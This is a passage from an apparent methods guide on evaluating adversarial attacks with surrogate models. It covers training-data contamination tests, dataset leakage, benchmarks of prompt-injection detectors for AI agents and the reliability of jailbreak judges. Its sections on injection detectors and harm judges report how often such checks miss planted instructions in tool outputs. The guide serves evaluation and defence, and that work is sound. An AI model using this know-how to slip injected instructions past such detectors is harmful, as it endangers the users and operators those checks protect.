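### Membership tests

A membership test tries to determine directly whether a document was in a model's training data. Some tests need the model's word probabilities, so they don't work on many closed models. Black-box tests use only the model's answers.

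*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compared four black-box tests on six models, using scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. In the tests, the models had to fill in a missing name, continue a passage, pick the original passage from a set of paraphrases, or rank passages by how likely they were to come from a given document. Every result had an AUC between 0.42 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

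Capable models often pass these tests on papers they can't have seen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original passage for 92% of papers from 2020, but also for 82% of papers from after its training cutoff. A correct answer on one paper is therefore very weak evidence that the model has memorized it.

Janicki and colleagues assumed from the dates alone which documents the models had seen. In *PerProb*, Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025) call this practice unreliable because training data can leave out older documents and include some from after the cutoff. If the assumptions were wrong, a good test would look worse than it is.

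*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a newer method that does better. It estimates the missing probabilities from the text a model generates. On commercial models, it detected an average of 42% of the documents in the training data while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 21 of 50 seen articles and wrongly flag two or three of 50 unseen ones. This is enough to show that a data set contains many seen articles, but the method would miss more than half of them.

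Membership tests also look only for remembered text. A model can fail every one of them and still know how the story ended.

### A test sequence for a closed model

Suppose the researcher in the fake-news case has to use a closed model that returns only written answers. They turn off search, fix the model version and prepare two matched sets of articles, one from well before the training cutoff and one from after the model's release.

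The first test uses open questions, because a correct answer of "real" or "fake" may be a guess. In separate sessions, the researcher gives the model an article's headline and asks what happened afterwards, or whether a fact-checking site rated the claim and how. To test memory of the wording, the researcher gives the model the opening paragraph and asks it to continue. The researcher then does the same with the new articles. The model can't remember the answers for these, so its rate of correct answers on them measures how often it succeeds by guessing.

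The model then labels both sets with the names shown and with the names masked. The researcher records recall for real and fake articles separately, so that if the model shifts towards one answer, higher recall on one class can't hide a collapse in recall on the other. A membership test is worth adding only if the researcher is particularly concerned that the model remembers the articles' wording.

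| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct answers about verdicts or later events are commoner for old articles | The model remembers labels or outcomes. |
| Such answers are equally rare for both sets | Weak evidence against memory, since the model may refuse or may need the full article to recall the story. |
| Masking costs more accuracy on old articles | Memory tied to names probably raises the score. |
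| Masking costs the same on both | The names mostly provide useful information, or the model recognises the old stories without them. |
| Accuracy is lower on new articles | Memory, or harder articles. The human labels help to decide which. |
| Accuracy is the same on both | Memory adds little, unless the new articles are easier. |

Suppose that the tests give the following invented results. The 72% for old articles is the score without search from the earlier example.

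| | Names shown | Names masked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old articles | 72% | 62% | 10 points |
| New articles | 65% | 62% | 3 points |

Masking lowers accuracy by 7 points more on the old articles, which suggests that memory adds about 7 points to the score. The equal scores with masked names suggest that the two sets are about equally hard. If 65% is the model's accuracy on articles it doesn't recognise, the formula for benign accuracy gives 0.72 = r + (1 − r) × 0.65, so r is 0.20, meaning that the model recognises about a fifth of the old articles.

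A small study can detect only a large effect of memory. With 100 articles in each set, chance could easily produce a 7-point gap between old and new articles, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 20 points. With 1,000 in each set, it runs from about 3 to 11.

The researcher should also run the attack on the new articles. The surrogate recognises few or none of them, so the drop in accuracy there is close to the attack's true effect on judgement, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate k. The provider may train the next version of the model on these articles, so they may not be new to that version.

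## Leakage in the data set and the prompt

A surrogate that can't search and has no memorized information about the news may still label articles correctly without judging them. For instance, if every real article in a data set names the same news agency, the surrogate can identify the real articles by that name alone.

The risk depends partly on whether the surrogate is fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) or only prompted. A fine-tuned model can pick up any pattern that separates the classes. A prompted model can't learn a data set's quirks this way, but it may have learned in earlier training that a certain agency is reliable, and it can use any hint left in the prompt.

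### Copies of test items in the training data

Researchers who fine-tune a model train it on one part of the data and test it on another. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of test items leaking into the training part. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small model for computer code, to detect vulnerabilities, using three public data sets. For each data set they then trained five more models, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test items to the training data. Leaking 20% raised the F1 score by 0.08–0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as the leak grew.

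Under the formula given earlier, a model that always gets leaked items right gains r(1 − a) in accuracy, where r is the leaked share and a is its accuracy on the other items. For a fixed a, this gain grows linearly with r. With r = 0.2 and a = 0.5, it is 0.1. The formula is for accuracy, so it matches F1 scores only roughly.

Evertz and colleagues judged that leakage, which includes test items appearing in a model's original training data, was at least likely in 47 of the 72 papers they examined. But when they gave seven existing models the first half of each of 100 vulnerability-related functions and 100 programmers' notes, no model closely reproduced the rest of any of them. They take this as strong evidence against leakage in that data set, but the test could detect only memorized wording, not memorized labels.

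Copies also get into both the training and test data by accident. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles. After a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.7 points, because the classifier got nearly all the other articles right (a was close to 1 in the formula).

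A search for exact copies misses lightly edited ones. In *GATE AI*, an evaluation of their own company's detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) group texts that share about 80% of their five-character sequences. They keep each group on one side of the split, then compare the score with the one from an ordinary split. The difference estimates how much the copies contribute to the score.

Paraphrases need another method because they share few sequences. A program can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for test items whose embeddings are close to those of training items. In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, had little word-for-word overlap with the training data, but about 15% of its items had a close paraphrase there, above the study's limit of 5%. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that at least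 99.7% of its test instructions had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or more. A suitable similarity cut-off depends on the program that makes the embeddings, so researchers should read the closest pairs before choosing the cut-off.

In an attack evaluation, every reworded article is a near-duplicate of its original, so both versions have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the surrogate may be trained on an original and then tested on its reworded version, which will make the attack look weaker than it is.

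A stricter split can also lower the score for reasons other than leakage. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker inserts into a model's input to override its original ones. Akhi built the 5,441 prompts in the data set from shared templates. With a random split, the detector scored 100%, and 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. On prompts with new documents, new wording and three attack types missing from the training data, it scored 75.5%.

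Most of that gap probably comes from the unfamiliar attack types. When Akhi added just 24 examples of two of these types to the training data, accuracy on a subset of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. To measure the effect of copies alone, a researcher should therefore use the same attack types in the training and test data.

### Classes that come from different places

All the real articles in the collection that Verma audited came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's "subject" field had a perfect F1 score, because no subject label occurs in both classes. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

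Cleaning the data did very little to reduce the leakage. With the subject field already excluded, removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words. The remaining difference is house style. For example, agency reports name weekdays and attribute statements with "said", while the flagged sites mention videos and featured images.

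The trained classifiers were barely better than guessing when Verma tested them on LIAR, a set of statements checked by PolitiFact. Those statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the change in length may explain some of the failure. But the high scores didn't reflect a general ability to recognise false claims.

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested directly whether a classifier recognises sites. In their data, each article takes its label from the reliability rating of its site. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 96.9% with a random split and 80.4% when all the test articles came from new sites. They then gave each site a random label and retrained the model with a random split. The labels no longer had anything to do with reliability, but the model still scored 95.0%, so it could only have learned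 which site each article came from.

Shuffling labels can reveal source cues only if all the articles from a site get the same random label. Verma shuffled labels article by article and retrained the classifier, and its results fell to chance. This test can expose a programming error that passes test labels to the model, but it can't reveal source cues, because recognising a site doesn't help the classifier when each of the site's articles has its own random label. Goehausen and Sousa compared their detector's existing answers with shuffled labels, without retraining, and took the chance-level result as confirmation that there was no leakage. Any detector would pass that test, because existing answers can match shuffled labels only by chance.

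Splitting by date doesn't solve the problem either. In both news studies, accuracy hardly changed on later articles, presumably because a site's style stays much the same from year to year.

A source cue counts as leakage if the website's filter would not have it, as with a subject field that exists only in the data set. House style is available to a real filter, and an attacker who imitates it exploits a real weakness, but a data set like the one Verma studied exaggerates how well style predicts truth.

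Rewording a text doesn't change a subject field, so the model can still use that field to classify the text, which makes the attack look weaker. Rewording may also remove most of the house style, and losing that cue can make the attack look stronger.

### Holding out a whole data set

Many researchers combine several public data sets, which creates the same problem on a larger scale. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 data sets containing about 105,000 prompts, some benign and some malicious, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. The classifiers were simple statistical models whose input was a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

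Fomin tested them in two ways. The first, ordinary cross-validation, divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats this until every part has been the test set, so each data set appears in both training and testing. The second trains on all the data sets except one, tests on that one and repeats this for each data set. Two similar data sets counted as one here, so there were 17 rounds.

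Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Eleven of the 17 data sets contain only one class and can't have an AUC of their own, so Fomin pooled the predictions from all rounds and calculated a single AUC.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole data set held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
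| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the largest is 16.9 according to the AUCs in the table. Pooling may account for part of these gaps, because each round trains a new classifier, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy on single data sets, which involves no pooling, also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six with official test sets.

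Another classifier predicted which data set each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time from activations recoded in a form meant to separate individual concepts, and 89.1% of the time from the original activations. Always choosing the largest data set would be right about 14% of the time.

Knowing which data set a prompt came from is nearly enough to predict its label. Giving every prompt the more common label in its data set would be right about 90% of the time, based on the published sizes and class shares.

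This doesn't prove that the classifiers relied on such shortcuts, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The gap measures how much worse a classifier does on unfamiliar data, and leakage is only one possible reason for it. Another is that holding out a data set can remove most of the training examples of one kind of attack.

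### One detector, two very different scores

A researcher may choose a detector using a benchmark that was part of the detector's training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) looked for this in detectors that protect AI agents. These agents use tools to read emails, calendars and web pages, and the detector screens each tool's output for injected instructions. Liu tested fifteen detectors and two general language models acting as judges.

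The benign examples needed no human labels. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, supplies the correct series of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls directly, without a language model and with no attack in the data, so all 339 outputs were benign by construction. The same method gave 1,533 benign outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

To get malicious examples, Liu planted attacks in the data, reran the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt, which searched the outputs for the attack text, failed because AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so every output containing one of the attacks was labelled "benign".

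The table gives the share of injections each detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of benign outputs (1% false positives). Liu set each threshold on the same benign outputs used in the test, which favours the detectors. The third benchmark, BIPIA, has instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector or judge | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
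| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard had the best score on BIPIA, 95.1%, and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The BIPIA score counts only attack strings that weren't in that data, and including the others would raise it only to 97.9%. Leaving out the known strings made little difference because the new ones came from the same source and were embedded in the same kinds of text. Nearly a third of BIPIA's clean emails were also in PIGuard's training data.

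Training on attack instructions in a different form didn't help PIGuard detect them. Its training data included 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. It flagged 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack text in its training data. Its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses.

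Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than shared attack strings. The PIGuard results support this, though the comparison used only nine new instructions and could have missed a modest benefit from familiar ones. The conclusion is less certain as a general rule, because only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough training data to check. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, and its documentation mentions no such training.

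The judges saw the user's request along with each tool output. On AgentDojo, both did better than nine of the fifteen detectors but about 25 points worse than the best one. On τ-bench, the better judge was 22 points behind the best detector. Both judges missed most BIPIA injections, perhaps because the prompt asked about unrequested actions or tasks, while some BIPIA attacks only change how the agent answers. Liu tried only one prompt, so the judges might have done better with a different question.

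Before using an existing detector, or a model fine-tuned as one, a researcher should search its training data for the test items and for other items in the same format. If the developers haven't published the data, the best available check is to test it on a second benchmark with a different format.

### Hints in the prompt, the examples and the evidence

A prompt can reveal the label through a file name such as "fake_017.txt", a web address, or the order of the items if the surrogate labels several at once. To check for this, the researcher deletes only the article from each finished prompt and asks the surrogate for a label. If nothing leaks, the surrogate should do no better than it would by always giving the more common label. In a similar check by Akhi, a rule that used only the position of instructions scored 54.4%, slightly better than guessing.

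The researcher should also run a program that lists every difference between the prompts for the original and reworded versions of an article. Only the article should differ. The LLVM study described earlier would have failed this check, because its prompts mentioned obfuscation only when the code was obfuscated.

Worked examples are a problem if they resemble the test items too closely. When Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of prompt injections, adding three worked examples raised the share it caught from 11.0% to 46.0% and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 3.5%. The examples may have clarified the task, or they may have matched the attacks in the test. Rerunning the test with examples from unrelated sources would help to distinguish these explanations. In the fake-news case, the researcher can use the embedding search to find and replace examples about the same story as a test article.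 This check matters most when a program selects the labelled articles most similar to each test item as its examples.

Evidence supplied with an article may state the verdict, as the PolitiFact summaries in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment did. Searching for words such as "debunked" and for the names of fact-checking sites finds the obvious cases. To find the rest, the researcher can give the surrogate the evidence without the article and ask for the label. The surrogate will guess some labels correctly from the topic alone, so people should read the evidence for each label it gets right. They can then delete any sentence that gives the verdict and repeat the test with the article included.

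### A worked audit

Suppose that the researcher in the fake-news case decides to fine-tune the surrogate and collects 430 new articles. All the results below are invented.

The researcher first checks for duplicates by searching for shared wording and similar embeddings, and deletes 30 surplus copies after reading them. This leaves 400 articles from 20 sites, 160 fake and 240 real.

The researcher next deletes the article from each prompt and tests the surrogate before any fine-tuning. It labels 71% of these prompts correctly, although always answering "real" would score 60%. The prompts still include each article's web address, and the model has learned the reputations of some of the sites. When the researcher removes the addresses, the score falls to 60%.

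The source-only baseline assigns each article the more common label among the other articles from its site, without using its text. Eight sites have only real articles (150 in total) and six have only fake ones (100), so the baseline labels all 250 correctly. The other six sites have 90 real and 60 fake articles, with more real than fake at each. The baseline labels all of these as real and is right about 90. In total, it labels 340 of the 400 articles correctly, or 85%.

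The researcher then fine-tunes and tests the surrogate with two kinds of five-part cross-validation. One assigns articles to parts at random, and the other, a grouped split, keeps all the articles from a site in the same part. Both keep the reworded version of an article in the same part as its original. The parts should have similar shares of fakes, because Goehausen and Sousa found that uneven shares had distorted an earlier version of their comparison.

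| Articles from | Number | Source-only rule | Surrogate, random split | Surrogate, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with one class | 250 | 100% | 98% | 78% |
| Sites with both classes | 150 | 60% | 82% | 74% |
| All sites | 400 | 85% | 92% | 76.5% |

The surrogate's 92% accuracy is only 7 points above that of the source-only rule. On sites with both classes, where the source is a weak predictor of the class, the surrogate beats the rule by 22 points, so it has learned something besides how to identify sites. The grouped split lowers its accuracy most on sites with one class, as expected if it had been recognising those sites.

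With so few sites, the grouped result depends heavily on which sites are grouped together. Zhou and colleagues repeated their split by site five times, and accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The researcher should repeat the grouped split with different groupings and report the range.

Suppose that rewording the articles lowers accuracy from 92% to 70% with the random split, a drop of 22 points, and from 76.5% to 63% with the grouped split, a drop of 13.5 points. The drop is probably larger with the random split because rewording also removes the house style that the surrogate had used to recognise familiar sites. If the website's filter mostly receives articles from new sites, 13.5 points is the better estimate. If it mostly receives articles from sites it trained on, 22 points may be closer, because the filter could lose the same cue.

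## Checking the surrogate against human labels

In the fake-news case, fact-checkers have already ruled on every article, so their verdicts serve as reference labels for the stand-in detector. No such labels exist for the label check, which tests whether a reworded article still makes its original claim. People have to judge that, and a surrogate can replace them only if its answers match theirs closely enough.

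Suppose the researcher now has 2,000 articles and rewords each one twice, once by swapping words for synonyms and once by rewriting every sentence. The 4,000 reworded articles are too many for two people to check, so the researcher uses a language model other than the stand-in detector. This model reads the fact-checked claim and an article, then answers "present" if the article makes the claim and "missing" if it doesn't. The results for this example are again invented.

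### From sample to verdict

The researcher first runs the surrogate on every version of the articles, including the originals, and then draws articles for people to label. The originals, the synonym swaps and the full rewrites each need their own sample, because a surrogate that works reliably on ordinary prose may fail on text that an attack has distorted. Each sample includes fake and real articles, some that the surrogate labeled "missing" and some that it labeled "present".

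Three people then label the sampled articles, using the same written rule as the surrogate. They work separately, after a practice round on other articles, and their majority vote is the reference label. They see the articles in mixed order and don't know what the surrogate answered or which articles are reworded. Otherwise, they might accept the surrogate's answer or look harder for damage in articles they know were attacked.

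| | Full rewrites | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate answered "missing" | 400 | 100 |
| People agreed, out of 100 checked | 80 | 60 |
| Surrogate answered "present" | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| People said "missing", out of 100 checked | 5 | 2 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 80% | 61% |
| Estimated specificity | 95% | 98% |

Sensitivity here is the share of missing claims that the surrogate catches. For the full rewrites, 80% of the 400 "missing" answers are right, so the surrogate catches 320 missing claims. Of the 1,600 "present" answers, 5% are wrong, so it misses 80. Sensitivity is therefore 320 / (320 + 80), or 80%. The raw sample counts would give 80 out of 85, or 94%, which is too high because "missing" answers make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the full set.

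If people had checked only the "missing" answers, the researcher would know the surrogate's precision but nothing about the missing claims it failed to flag. Those errors matter most here, because the evaluation may then count bad rewrites as successful attacks.

The estimate for the synonym swaps depends on just two articles. With two errors in 100, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.2% to 7%, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 31% to 93%.

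The researcher should decide what error rate is acceptable before anyone labels an article. Suppose the error rate is the share of bad rewrites among those the surrogate accepts, and the top of its 95% interval can be at most 8%. The synonym swaps pass because the top of their interval is 7%. The full rewrites fail because, with five errors in 100, the top of their interval is 11%. If people check another 300 "present" answers and the error rate stays at 5%, the top falls to 7.6% and the full rewrites pass too.

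A surrogate that catches every positive in a human-labeled sample may still miss others. Suppose people find 40 articles with missing claims and the surrogate has caught all 40. If its true miss rate were 7.2%, it would catch all 40 with a probability of 0.928⁴⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit on its miss rate is therefore about 7%. When the surrogate misses none, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of positives in the sample, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 positives.

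### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many studies validate the surrogate by reporting only raw agreement, the share of items that the surrogate and the people label the same way. Raw agreement looks high whenever one label is much more common, because two labellers who nearly always give that label will usually agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then

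kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa's correction for chance agreement creates a problem when nearly all items share a label. In the table below, the surrogate is equally good on two sets of 1,000 articles, catching 90% of the missing claims and correctly accepting 95% of the rest in each.

| | Originals | Reworded articles |
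|---|---|---|
| People say "missing" | 20 | 500 |
| Surrogate also says "missing" | 18 | 450 |
| People say "present" | 980 | 500 |
| Surrogate also says "present" | 931 | 475 |
| Raw agreement | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Kappa is less than half as high on the originals as on the modified inputs, although the surrogate's error rates are the same. Raw agreement is also misleading, because a surrogate that always answered "present" would reach 98% on the originals. Reporting sensitivity and specificity, along with the counts used to calculate them, avoids both problems.

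The same effect appears in real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for more than two people. Pairs of them agreed on 88% of texts about fiscal policy and 90% of texts about commercial issues. Alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy but 0.37 for commercial issues, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive.

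Kappa is useless when people give nearly every item the same label. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had two people label 80 chatbot responses, nearly all of which they considered harmful. They agreed on 75, but the counts imply a kappa of zero or slightly below, because two people who almost always answer "harmful" would agree about as often by chance. Gao instead reported the raw agreement and how many harmful control items each person recognised (12 out of 12 and 11 out of 12).

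### An audit with near-chance accuracy

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tests the judges that decide whether an attack succeeded. It sends 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four victim models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that range from plain requests to automatically optimised prompts.

People rated the responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses. Hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-item quiz, rated another 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

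Four language models trained to detect harmful content then judged 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful according to the human ratings, so guessing would score 50%. The judge that comes with HarmBench correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't help. On Llama's responses, a judge called JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing.

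The study concludes that judges in adversarial settings are little more accurate than chance, based on human ratings of only those responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already labeled harmful. The researchers limited the ratings this way to save money, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal that any judge would label correctly. As a result, every harmless response in the test was one that StrongREJECT had mislabeled.

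Suppose two judges label 1,000 responses, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and each is correct on 90% of each kind. The first judge flags 90 harmful responses and 90 harmless ones, and people rate only those 180. If the judges' errors were unrelated, the second judge would label about 90% of the 180 correctly. But if it shares most of the first judge's mistakes, it might flag 60 of the 90 harmless responses and 85 of the 90 harmful ones. It would then label only 115 of the 180 correctly, or 64%, although its accuracy on all 1,000 would still be 90%.

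The near-chance figures therefore describe judges' accuracy on a selected, harder set of responses, not on all the responses in an attack evaluation. They still matter because studies count the responses that a judge labels harmful as successful attacks. The audit provides no information about harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the labeling rule. The raters counted partial answers with heavy caveats as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work. A judge trained on a different definition of harmful would be marked wrong on such cases even if it read the responses correctly.

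The paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. If so, about one in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged was harmful, but if the counts are swapped instead, nearly four in five were.

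### Why a panel of judges doesn't fix this

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges tend to mislabel the same responses, so a majority vote among them removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. On responses that all the other judges had mislabelled, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17%, another's from 59% to 30% and a third's from 51% to 23%. The judges' average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either, and for some requests the judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong.

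The selection probably exaggerates this overlap, because StrongREJECT had misclassified all the harmless responses, and they may share whatever feature caused the error. But a study that uses a panel to confirm one judge's positives selects responses in the same way.

The researchers also propose a subset of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%. For all 100 requests, the paper gives an accuracy of 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. The researchers chose the 41 by how accurate the judges had been on them, so some of the improvement comes from the selection itself. Requests that are easier to judge may also leave out the kinds of harm an evaluation most needs to measure.

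### The same judge on a broader set

The HarmBench judge did far better in Gao's June 2026 comparison. Gao used 596 chatbot responses, each labeled by three people, and took the majority vote as the reference label. The set included responses that no judge had preselected. Gao compared the HarmBench judge with three small general-purpose models, each given a short instruction to decide whether the response complied with the harmful request.

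The last column below isn't in the paper but follows from its figures. People labelled about 270 of the responses harmful, or 45%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Share it would count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

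The same responses would give an attack success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four judges but finds only about a sixth of the harmful responses. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy is 57%, only two points above the 55% that always answering "not harmful" would score.

Gao recommends specialised classifiers over general models for this job, but the evidence is weak. HarmBench's developers built this set to validate the same specialised classifier, which favours it in the comparison. The general models had at most 7 billion parameters. Gao didn't tune their prompt and acknowledges that its wording may explain part of their low recall. A larger model or a better prompt might do much better.

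The HarmBench judge's accuracy was 90% here and as low as 45% in the Coin Flip audit. The two sets of responses differ in how the researchers selected them, which victim models and attacks produced them, and what the human labellers counted as harmful, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Researchers may learn very little from a judge's published accuracy about its accuracy on a new set of attacks.

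Human and model labels can also agree closely. *SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind audit of 100 records of AI agents' actions in which people and a language-model judge agreed on 96%, with four false alarms and no missed attacks. People can often check a log to see whether an agent took a particular action, but the harmfulness of a text is more open to interpretation.

### When people disagree with each other

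Human labels contain errors too, which limits how well any surrogate can score against them. Suppose that each article has one right answer, that people make independent mistakes, and that any two of them agree on 85% of articles. Each person must then be right about 92% of the time. A perfect surrogate would score only 92% against one person's labels, but 98% against the majority vote of three. This is a good reason to pay for three labels per article.

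Some texts may have no single right answer. Nakamura and colleagues looked for these by giving 13 language models the same texts and written rules they had used. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven studies, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

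The models matched human labels less often on texts that the researchers disagreed about. In the first group of studies, the models matched the third researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other, but only 66% of the time when they disagreed.

A vague rule caused some of this disagreement. For one study of how leaders discuss an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and relabelled the texts. Their agreement with each other (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more, although two weaker models did worse with the longer rule.

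Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human labels to those of recent models. But the three of them labeled the data without training or practice on these tasks, and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably agree more and set a higher standard. Equal agreement also doesn't show that people and models are equally accurate, since they can make the same mistakes.

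One proposal is to use disagreement between models to find difficult texts for people to review. This is compatible with the Coin Flip result, because disagreement is a useful sign that an item is hard even though agreement is weak evidence that the models' label is right.

Rewording an article in an attack evaluation can make it harder for people to label too, so the researcher should report human agreement separately for the originals and for each attack. If agreement falls from 95% to 80%, some of the surrogate's apparent loss of accuracy comes from less reliable reference labels. Reporting the surrogate's accuracy separately on unanimous and split votes also helps, because dropping the split votes would overstate its accuracy on the full set.

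### The Alternative Annotator Test

Accuracy figures alone don't settle whether a surrogate is good enough to replace a person, because people don't always match the majority vote either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for deciding this. It needs at least three people to label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.

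1. Set aside one of the three labellers, say Anna.
2. For each article, work out what share of the other two labellers gave the same answer as the surrogate, and what share gave the same answer as Anna.
3. Count the articles on which the surrogate does at least as well as Anna, and those on which Anna does at least as well as the surrogate. Ties count for both.
4. Give the surrogate an allowance, because it is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the labellers are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
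5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the surrogate's share of articles is significantly higher than Anna's share minus the allowance. If it is, the surrogate wins against Anna.
6. Repeat this for the other two labellers, with a correction for running several tests. The surrogate passes if it wins against at least half of the labellers.

Suppose the surrogate does at least as well as Anna on 88 of 100 articles, and Anna does at least as well as the surrogate on 90. Anna is ahead by 0.02. With an allowance of 0.15, the test statistic is (0.02 − 0.15) / 0.047, or about −2.8, and the surrogate wins. Without the allowance, it would lose. A pass therefore means that the surrogate is not much worse than one more labeller of the same kind.

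Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten data sets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The models almost always failed when the allowance was below 0.05 and nearly always passed when it was above 0.3, so a researcher should fix the allowance in advance and explain the choice.

Results also varied between questions on the same data set. Every model tested on images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape. A surrogate therefore needs a separate test for each question it will be used to answer.

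Skewed labels can distort this test too. In one set of article summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed the test for factual consistency, apparently because it also gave the top score most of the time, while models that used the whole scale failed. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. They also warn that a surrogate can pass because the human labellers it is compared with are weak, so researchers should report how well the labellers agreed.

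### A version for changing groups of labellers

The original test can't be used when different people label different items, as often happens with crowd workers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) extends the test and requires only that each item have at least three labels, from anyone.

1. Draw a random sample of items from the data, as many as there are in total, allowing repeats.
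2. For each item, draw three of its human labels. Then make a copy of this set and replace one label at random with the surrogate's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed ones.
4. Allow the mixed labels a small loss of agreement, equal to 10% of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56.
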